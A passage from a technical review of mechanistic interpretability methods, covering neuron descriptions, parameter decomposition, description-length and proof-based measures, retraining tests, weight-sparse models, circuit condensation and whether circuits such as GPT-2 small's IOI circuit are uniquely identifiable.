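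*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to judge whether a neuron would become active in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. Where neurons are strongly active, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

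These results show that many neurons are easier to describe than researchers once thought. But different neurons matter on different inputs, so a person could not ignore 92.2% of them. Random text is an easy comparison, because it seldom mentions the neuron's subject. Heap and colleagues obtained good descriptions even from networks with random weights, so good descriptions alone don't show that neurons are the right unit. A comparison with random directions, which Tigges and colleagues include among their baselines, tests this more directly.

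### Splitting the weights into parts

The main objection to using neurons as units, as Sharkey and colleagues put it in 2025, is that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. A neuron may take part in several computations, each of which may involve many neurons. Another line of research therefore looks for units in the weights.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all the network's weights θ as a sum of "parameter components":

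θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C

They set three conditions:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions.

Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2). We can split it into two matrices that add up to the original, one with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) and the other with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The input (1, 0) needs only the first matrix. Two equal halves would also add up to the original, but every input would then need both.

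Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains the components with one loss for each condition. The first is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's importance on an input, keeps the *k* most important components, and compares the resulting output with the original. The third penalises components for using more directions than necessary.

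The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks. One stored more features than it had neurons, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on *k*, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. They split each weight matrix into smaller pieces of the form *uv*ᵀ. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a piece as reading information along direction *v* and writing it along direction *u*. For each input, a small learned function gives every piece *c* an importance *g*_c between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between *g*_c and 1 and, slightly simplified,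 minimises

(error in the weights) + β₁ × (error in the output) + β₂ × Σ *g*_cᵖ

A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The output error therefore stays small only if the network can do without the unimportant pieces in any combination. The last term lowers the importances as far as possible. This method recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

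The requirement about combinations affects what counts as minimal. If each node of the cancelling-pair network is a separate piece, both constants count as important, because removing either one alone changes the output. In the OR network, only one of A and B has to count as important, because shrinking the other by any amount leaves the output correct. The smallest set of important pieces can therefore include parts that cancel each other out but omit a redundant route.

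Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In addition to shrinking pieces at random, they searched for the combinations that did the most damage. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 important at each token position. Those 205 contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the decomposed matrices.

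The last column of the table gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss.

| Version of the network | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The important pieces alone are far from sufficient. The decomposition also broke down when the search for damaging combinations ran longer. The KL divergence from the original network rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160, compared with 67.2 for a network with all these weights set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search is not necessarily desirable.

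In this small model, a 4.8% rise in loss was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute, so the 2.9% rise in the neuron results, which Tigges and colleagues call modest, could matter more than it seems. But the relationship between loss and compute differs between models.

One advantage of Bushnaq and colleagues' method over dictionaries is that the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available eightfold. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The researchers also compared the two approaches by counting active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP, and active parameters. Their method had a lower loss at the same size on all three measures, but it no longer led consistently when they matched the training objectives.

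### Description length in bits

Counting bits makes it possible to add up costs that other units leave out. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then lists the active features for each token. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the list takes at most about

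L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm is the cost of identifying a feature. A larger dictionary may need fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits.

For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active per token, and use 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. The formula gives 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report a description length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure, but it also transmits less information, because it explains only 93% of the variance.

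These figures exclude the dictionary, which would take about 134 million bits at the same precision. The savings on activations would offset this after about 34,000 tokens. For a large dataset the dictionary's size is negligible, but a person who wants to understand the network still has to learn 25,000 features.

The shortest description is not always the sparsest. Suppose that properties A and B are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for each property. Its rival has three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. If a feature is active on a share *p* of inputs, an efficient code needs an average of

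H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits to record whether it is active.

| How often the properties occur | Dictionary | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on half of inputs, independently | two features | 1 | 2 × H(0.5) = 2.00 |
| Each on half of inputs, independently | three features | 0.75 | 3 × H(0.25) = 2.43 |
| Together on 9%, each alone on 0.5% | two features | 0.19 | 2 × H(0.095) = 0.91 |
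| Together on 9%, each alone on 0.5% | three features | 0.10 | H(0.09) + 2 × H(0.005) = 0.53 |

The three-feature dictionary is sparser in both cases, but it takes fewer bits only when the properties usually occur together. The bit counts differ because each feature is encoded separately. A code that encoded all the features together would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate encoding by arguing that people need to understand each feature without tracking all the others.

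They also compared SAEs with equal reconstruction errors on images of handwritten digits. Dictionaries with many active features contained small fragments of digits, and very sparse ones contained nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained longer pen strokes that several digits could share.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole explanations. Its measure, compositional description length, adds the description lengths of the wiring between the parts, the contents of the parts, and the interpretation of those contents in human terms. The first two depend only on the model, while the third also depends on what the reader already understands.

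Their worked example is a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input numbers. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 80 bits for each box or wire.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits (16 per box or wire) | Bits (80 per box or wire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
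| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Two tasks that share a part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Two separate paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Gauderis and colleagues note that the constants matter less than which description is shorter. But the constants can affect which is shorter, since the single matrix is the shortest description when wiring adds a lot to the length. They also do not calculate how much interpretation adds to the total. They argue that separating the two paths does not increase this amount, but for a real network it could be the largest and most subjective part of the total.

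### Proofs of accuracy

Another approach measures how much an explanation shortens a proof about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The paper measures the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

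One can always prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, but this takes many operations and requires no understanding. A proof that uses an explanation can skip most inputs, but it has to assume the worst case for anything that remains unexplained.

Suppose we explain that A copies X in the OR network but leave B unexplained. The output is guaranteed to be right when X is 1. When X is 0, the explanation doesn't rule out B being 1, so the guaranteed accuracy is only 50%. If we add that B also copies X, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 100%. The proof therefore reveals an omission that zero ablation misses.

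Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The table shows the average guarantee for several proofs. Unexplained dimensions are the quantities one would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the explanation's assumptions are right.

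| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what the head does | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |

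The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally left less unexplained but gave weaker guarantees. For proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger when the network's attention matched the simplified account more closely. A shorter proof with an equally strong guarantee is therefore evidence of better understanding. A weak guarantee is weaker evidence of a poor explanation, because it can also come from a crude proof, as the difference between 70.2% and 34.9% shows.

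Gross and colleagues also tested the approach on 604 more models with input lists of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for assessing causal explanations found by any other method, and cites two later papers that develop it. But the original experiments cover only very small networks without MLPs, and even there, small errors made the guarantee useless. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices that determine where the head attends (the one that encodes the input numbers and the head's query and key matrices), the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

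Suppose ten unexplained terms each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.3, so a network with a lead of 0.5 will usually still be right. But without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a drop of 1.0, so it can't guarantee that the network is right. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors partly cancel. They suggest estimating typical behavior instead of proving a guarantee that covers the worst case, which would give less certainty but make larger networks manageable.

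## Retraining from the discovered features

The tests described so far leave the network's weights unchanged. Researchers can also train or rebuild a model and measure how well it performs. Four such procedures are easy to confuse because each produces a performance score, but they test different things.

| Procedure | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Train a read-out on the concepts | a small added network | Do the concepts contain enough information for the task? |
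| Remove and retrain | the whole network, trained again without the removed inputs or parts | Can a network still learn the task without them? |
| Rebuild by hand | one part, with its weights set from a description | Is the description accurate enough to replace the part? |
| Train towards a small explanation | the network's own weights | Can the network do the task in a simpler way? |

### Training a read-out on the concepts

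The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which measures sufficiency, splits a network at a chosen layer. The lower layers turn an input *x* into an activation, and the upper layers, *h*, turn the activation into a prediction. Each concept is a direction at that layer, and its score measures how strongly the activation points that way, with low values cut to zero. A new function *g*, the read-out, converts the list of concept scores *v*(*x*) back into an activation for *h* to use. The completeness of the concepts is

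(best accuracy of *h*(*g*(*v*(*x*))) over all *g* − *a*ᵣ) / (accuracy of the full network − *a*ᵣ)

where *a*ᵣ is the accuracy of random guessing. Yeh and colleagues approximate the best *g* by training a two-layer network with 500 hidden units.

They applied the method to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the accuracy from the concepts alone is 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%. Two concepts matched mostly negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. Adding phrases typical of one concept to the reviews changed the average prediction from 0.516 to between 0.103 and 0.678, depending on the concept, so the classifier responds to such phrases.

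The completeness score can reveal a missing concept even when concepts matter only in combination. If the right answer is the XOR of several independent random bits, predicting it from all but one of them is no better than guessing, so the score is 0. It rises to 1 when the last bit is added.

However, the formula uses only accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often the read-out agrees with the network. In the film example, the network is wrong on 10% of reviews and the read-out on about 11%. If they were never wrong on the same review, they would disagree on about 21% of reviews.

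The read-out can also learn the task from information the network never used. Suppose a layer contains three bits, P, Q and R = P XOR Q, where R is the right answer and the only bit the upper layers read. If the proposed concepts are P and Q, a flexible *g* can calculate R and write it where the upper layers read it. The completeness is then 1, although ablating P and Q in the original network would not change any output. A linear *g* can get only three of the four combinations of P and Q right, which gives a completeness of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The score therefore depends on which functions the read-out can compute, just as a match with an algorithm depends on the alignment map.

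Yeh and colleagues send the output of *g* through the network's own upper layers, instead of training a new classifier, so that the score reflects the network's weights. This doesn't help in the example, because *g* has already computed the answer.

The method of Yeh and colleagues can still find the right concepts. They tested it on images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Study participants looked at the image patches closest to each concept and named the shape they had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes from the method's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis. Ablating the proposed concepts in the original network would be a useful further test because it would expose the problem with P and Q.

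### Removing features and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, comes from research on which pixels matter to an image classifier. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used it to compare methods that rate each pixel's importance. They replaced the highest-rated pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Removing the pixels that a good method rates highest should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels.

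Researchers retrain networks on altered images because a network can fail on such images simply from never having seen any like them. A standard classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of each image's pixels were removed, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

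Hooker and colleagues tested retraining on artificial data in which only four of the 16 inputs were informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless inputs as most important. Without retraining, removing inputs in this order quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless inputs were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

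Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose parts A and B of a network both copy the input bit X, and the output reads only A. Removing A lowers accuracy to 0.5. After retraining, the output can read B instead, and accuracy returns to 1. The recovery shows that the task doesn't require A, even though the original network relied on it. If accuracy doesn't recover, either the remaining parts lack the necessary information or training failed to find a way to use it.

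Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the one that produced the ratings. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. When accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. They therefore remove pixels in stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of some information is gone.

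On three collections of photographs, ratings from three basic methods did no better than random ratings. Two methods that combine many noisy ratings, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. But a higher score does not always mean that the ratings contain more information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed importance ratings without using the network or the data, so the processing could not add such information. It often improved the scores, which the paper attributes to a bias towards blurry ratings.

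### Rebuilding a part by hand

When a researcher sets the weights by hand, the network cannot relearn the task through training. The best-known example involves curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how earlier neurons combine lines and edges into curves. The researchers used this explanation to build artificial curve detectors from scratch, with a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers.

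When shown the same synthetic curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of sizes and angles. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical analysis of such research, concludes that the explanation accurately reflects how the circuit is organised.

This is strong evidence that the described mechanism is sufficient to detect curves, because a vague description could not have determined the weights. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 contains nothing else important, since different weights can produce similar responses. Synthetic curves also do not test everything the neurons do when the network classifies photographs.

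A more demanding test is to put the replacement into the original network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this with written descriptions. They approximated one MLP of a language model with a transcoder and had an automated system describe each of the transcoder's features. Another language model then read the descriptions and the surrounding text and predicted how active each feature should be. When they ran the original model using these predictions, its loss rose by about as much as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros. They got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream.

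The descriptions therefore had no measurable use as a replacement for the layer. Tigges and colleagues got much better results with simulated neurons, but their 73% figure concerns the damage from ablating a neuron where it is strongly active. Replacing a whole layer also requires predicting when thousands of features should be inactive, and small errors can add up.

The comparison with zeros matters because a bad replacement can pass if the network has a backup, as the OR network does. Researchers need to show that a replacement does better than ablation before they credit it.

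### Training around a dictionary

Researchers can also change the network to fit the explanation. For example, they can insert an SAE at one layer, keep it fixed, and fine-tune the network's weights until it performs well on the reconstructions.

Suppose a network answers a two-choice question using property P. The dictionary has no feature for P, but it has one for property Q, which agrees with P on 95% of inputs. Before fine-tuning, the network can only guess when it runs on the dictionary's features, so its accuracy is 50%. If fine-tuning teaches it to use Q instead, its accuracy rises to 95%. On a scale from guessing to the original accuracy of 100%, the dictionary's score has risen from 0% to 90%, although the dictionary hasn't changed. The new score measures how well a network can learn to use these features, and only the score before fine-tuning describes the original network.

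### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues constrain their weight-sparse transformers to be simple from the start of training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron has only a few connections.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss under mean ablation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

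One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so this explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did fail on long lists as predicted. Extra open brackets in a comment could also make it close a flat list with two brackets. These are good tests of the explanation because they check the whole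 model on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they explained in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues also think that full confidence in the circuits requires some form of causal scrubbing.

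A model trained this way from scratch has no earlier version that the explanation could misdescribe. However, people mostly use ordinary models, and a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match one. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to reach the level of the most capable systems.

They therefore also tried linking a weight-sparse model to an existing ordinary one. At each layer, a "bridge" translates activations from one model to the other, much as an SAE translates activations into features and back. Training rewards accurate translation and output that stays close to the ordinary model's when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

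In one test, researchers changed the weight-sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but two hand-picked signals cannot show that the models use the same circuits.

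### Condensing a circuit

*Circuit Condensation*, published in August 2026, starts with an existing model and changes it until one behaviour fits into a small circuit. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 1% to 2% of the model's size. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections with a gradient-based estimate of their importance.
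2. Prune the lowest-ranked 30%, which from then on carry activations from an altered prompt.
3. "Heal" the model by training the adapter until the circuit's output probabilities are close to the original model's.
4. Check the result on separate data. If the accuracy of the circuit or of the full adapted model has fallen too far, or the adapted model has become more than 5% worse at predicting general text, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

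The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's output probabilities rather than the right answers. As the paper points out, training on the right answers would let the adapter relearn the task through whatever connections were left, which is the same problem as with a flexible read-out. Matching probabilities makes this less likely, but it constrains only the outputs, not how the model computes them.

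The experiments covered 32 settings (four tasks on each of eight models with up to 4 billion parameters), with three runs of each. In 30 of the 32 settings, condensed circuits were smaller than those found by the best published search method that doesn't change the weights. On average, they were 8.1 times smaller.

| Task | Average reduction | Runs with a smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 18.2 times | 24 of 24 |
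| IOI | 17.7 times | 24 of 24 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 21 of 24 |
| Completing Python documentation | 2.7 times | 19 of 24 |
| All | 8.1 times | 88 of 96 |

Several controls show that the reduction comes from combining pruning with training. Running the same loop without changing the weights gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Healing without pruning left importance spread about as widely across connections as before. The effect was also specific to the chosen task. Condensing the IOI task typically made its circuit 16 times smaller, while circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size.

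Nineteen of the 96 circuits had at most 13 connections, few enough to test every subset. In 11 of them, no smaller subset was sufficient, so they are subset-minimal for the chosen accuracy threshold. Seven of the other eight had one to three more connections than needed. In the eighth, the method kept 12 connections where three were enough. These counts exclude the adapter and the weights inside each head and MLP.

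On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 58 connections and included 24 attention heads. Wang and colleagues had documented roles for 17 of these heads. In the unmodified model, an equally accurate circuit needed 256 connections and 61 heads, 36 of them without a documented role. But the condensed circuit lacks nine of the 26 documented heads, including three of the eight backup heads, so it is smaller partly because it is a less complete account of the original mechanism.

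### Whether the small circuit describes the original

The main objection to condensation is that the explanation now describes a different network. *Circuit Condensation* compares its circuits with the original models in several ways.

The circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. On IOI, the original models' median accuracy was 99.6%, so any circuit that always gave the right name would agree with them about as often. The subject-verb agreement task is more informative because the models make more errors on it. In a coarser version of the experiment, which treated each attention block as a single component, circuits for this task gave the original model's answer on only 74% to 95% of examples.

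The median KL divergence from the original was 0.215 across all runs. For IOI in GPT-2 small it was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the circuit of equal accuracy in the unmodified model. The result shows that the match extends to new sentences, but the adapter's training minimised this same divergence, so a circuit without such training would be unlikely to do as well.

Predicting the original model's errors is a better test, because the training didn't target it directly. The paper uses how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer to predict which inputs the original model will get wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every input the model gets wrong is ranked as more likely to be an error than every input it gets right. The condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits with the same number of connections in the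 unmodified models. The condensed circuits scored higher in 10 of the 11 settings with enough errors to test.

When the circuits in the unmodified models could be as large as necessary, their median score was 0.981. But in four of the 11 settings, the circuit was the whole network, which predicts its own errors perfectly. In the other seven, the median was 0.931 for these larger circuits and 0.829 for the condensed ones. Condensed circuits therefore retain much of the information about where the original fails, and more than other circuits of their size, but lose some.

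Unlike the comparisons above, one further test examines the model's internals by checking where the condensed connections rank in the original model. A median of 100% of them also appeared in the circuit found without changing the weights, compared with 8% for random connections. Much of this overlap is expected because the loop begins by removing the connections that rank lowest in the original model.

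An interchange intervention on the IOI task gives the most revealing result. It changes the signal from the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, then tests whether the answer changes as it should under Wang and colleagues' algorithm. The answer did so for 93.0% of sentence pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model, and 64.5% in the full unmodified model. This supports the claim that the condensed circuit follows the published algorithm, but it also supports the objection, because the unmodified model follows that algorithm less closely. The difference may come partly from circuit size, since a full model has other routes to the answer.

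The weight changes also matter for sufficiency. In the paper, the IOI circuit from the unmodified GPT-2 small performed at chance in two of three runs when cut to the condensed circuit's size. Apparently, the original model spreads the task over more connections, and training concentrated enough of the task in a few of them. A condensed circuit is therefore good evidence that a small part of the network can learn to produce the behaviour alone, but it cannot show that the original model relied on only those connections. It also provides a useful list of connections to examine in the original.

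The objection no longer applies if people use the adapted model instead of the original. In the adapted models, removing the circuit lowered median accuracy on IOI from 0.99 to 0.52, close to guessing, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. But the adapted models are somewhat worse than the originals at other tasks. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was typically 9% higher on Wikipedia articles and 1.7 times as high in the worst case. They were also 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

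## Whether other explanations pass the same tests

A circuit can pass every test described so far even if other circuits would pass them too. Researchers assume that no other circuit fits equally well when they write about "the IOI circuit" or build benchmarks that score a search method by how closely its result matches one known circuit. Statisticians call this uniqueness "identifiability".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability for a fixed choice of questions, allowed explanations and error measure. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences between explanations that the researcher has agreed not to count. If several explanations tie, better estimates of their errors will not break the tie.

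### A proof with two nodes

The same paper uses the OR network to prove that sufficiency and minimality together may not identify a unique circuit. Under zero ablation, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output on every input, while the empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1. Minimality eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so {A} and {B} must get the same sufficiency score. Ranking circuits by simplicity also leaves {A} and {B} tied if the ranking treats the two nodes alike.

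Testing predictions about interventions on single nodes can distinguish between the tied explanations. If someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit {B} does not contain A, so it still predicts that the output equals X.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | right | right | wrong when X = 0 |
| {B} | right | wrong when X = 0 | right |
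| {A, B} | right | right | right |

Only {A, B}, the circuit that the minimality requirement eliminated, gives the correct answer to every question. If at least one explanation gives correct answers to all the questions, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do. The questions to add are obvious in the OR network, but in a large network, redundant routes may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

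### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common such ties are by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two bits, P and Q. There are several ways to do this, including

(P OR Q) AND NOT (P AND Q)

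(P AND NOT Q) OR (Q AND NOT P)

An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. The researchers first looked for circuits and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to assign logic gates to each circuit that were consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. This makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

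They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 matches that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Interchange interventions therefore could not determine which algorithm this network used, although they can in the OR network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, but did not remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

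These counts overstate the number of serious rivals because they include circuits with superfluous parts. For example, the whole XOR network is one of the 85. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one candidate.

### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their search gives every connection an adjustable score and looks for a small set of connections that performs the task when all others are set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

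On the IOI task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both had 100% accuracy. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, pairs of circuits shared 5% to 11% of their connections. The circuits overlapped more in components than in connections, so they differ partly in how they link the same heads and MLPs.

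Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that all operate when it is undamaged, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Removing the smaller IOI circuit lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the larger circuit's connections remain. The larger circuit therefore doesn't keep working independently when the smaller one is removed. It may need the 96 connections they share, or other parts of the network may interfere with it.

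The circuits also have more in common than the overlap suggests. Across 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one IOI circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three of the 11, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, were 86.7% accurate on their own. When Chen and colleagues removed these three connections from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. New searches that could not use the three found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

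They argue that even these connections are not essential. Removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They also found accurate circuits without the three by splitting the task by the order of the names and searching each half separately. However, their searches found no good substitute for the three as a group when one circuit had to handle both orders.

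The head in this chain, 10.7, is a negative name mover in Wang and colleagues' circuit, meaning that it lowers the logits of names it attends to. With most of its inputs set to zero, it can't use the text to decide where to attend. It probably lowers the repeated name's logit more than the other name's just because the repeated name occurs twice. If so, the chain gets the right answer by a method that the intact network doesn't use, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

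Stricter requirements made circuits more alike. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the search rewarded only the right choice of name. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%. This fits the OR network example, where stricter requirements also left fewer candidates.

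### Why many circuits give similar outputs

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on a network having far more possible circuits than noticeably different outputs. For example, suppose a network has 20 connections and we consider all circuits that use exactly 10 of them.

1. Assume that each connection changes the right answer's lead by a fixed amount between −1 and 1, and that these amounts add up. Every circuit then changes the lead by a total between −10 and 10.
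2. Divide this range into 200 intervals of width 0.1.
3. There are 184,756 circuits, so at least one interval must contain 924 or more. Their effects on the lead differ by at most 0.1.
4. Only 100 other circuits share nine connections with any given circuit. An interval with 924 circuits must therefore include pairs that share eight or fewer. With enough circuits per interval, the same reasoning guarantees pairs that overlap very little.
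5. If one of these circuits gives the right answer a lead of more than 0.1, the others also give the right answer.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows, because matching circuits must fall in the same interval on every prompt. With two prompts there are 200² = 40,000 combinations of intervals, and at least five circuits must share one. With three there are eight million combinations, which is more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. The theorem counts one connection for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 connections and fewer than 10⁴⁷ circuits. At 200 intervals per prompt, the argument would stop guaranteeing a match at 21 prompts. Near-ties may still be common, since a connection probably has similar effects on similar prompts, but the counting argument doesn't prove that they are.

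The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The contributions of connections add up, which means ignoring the normalisation steps in a real transformer.
- The effect of each connection on the output is roughly linear, so it hardly depends on which other connections are present.
- The full network's preferred answer leads by at least some minimum margin on every prompt.
- Each circuit's logits differ from the full network's by less than half that margin.

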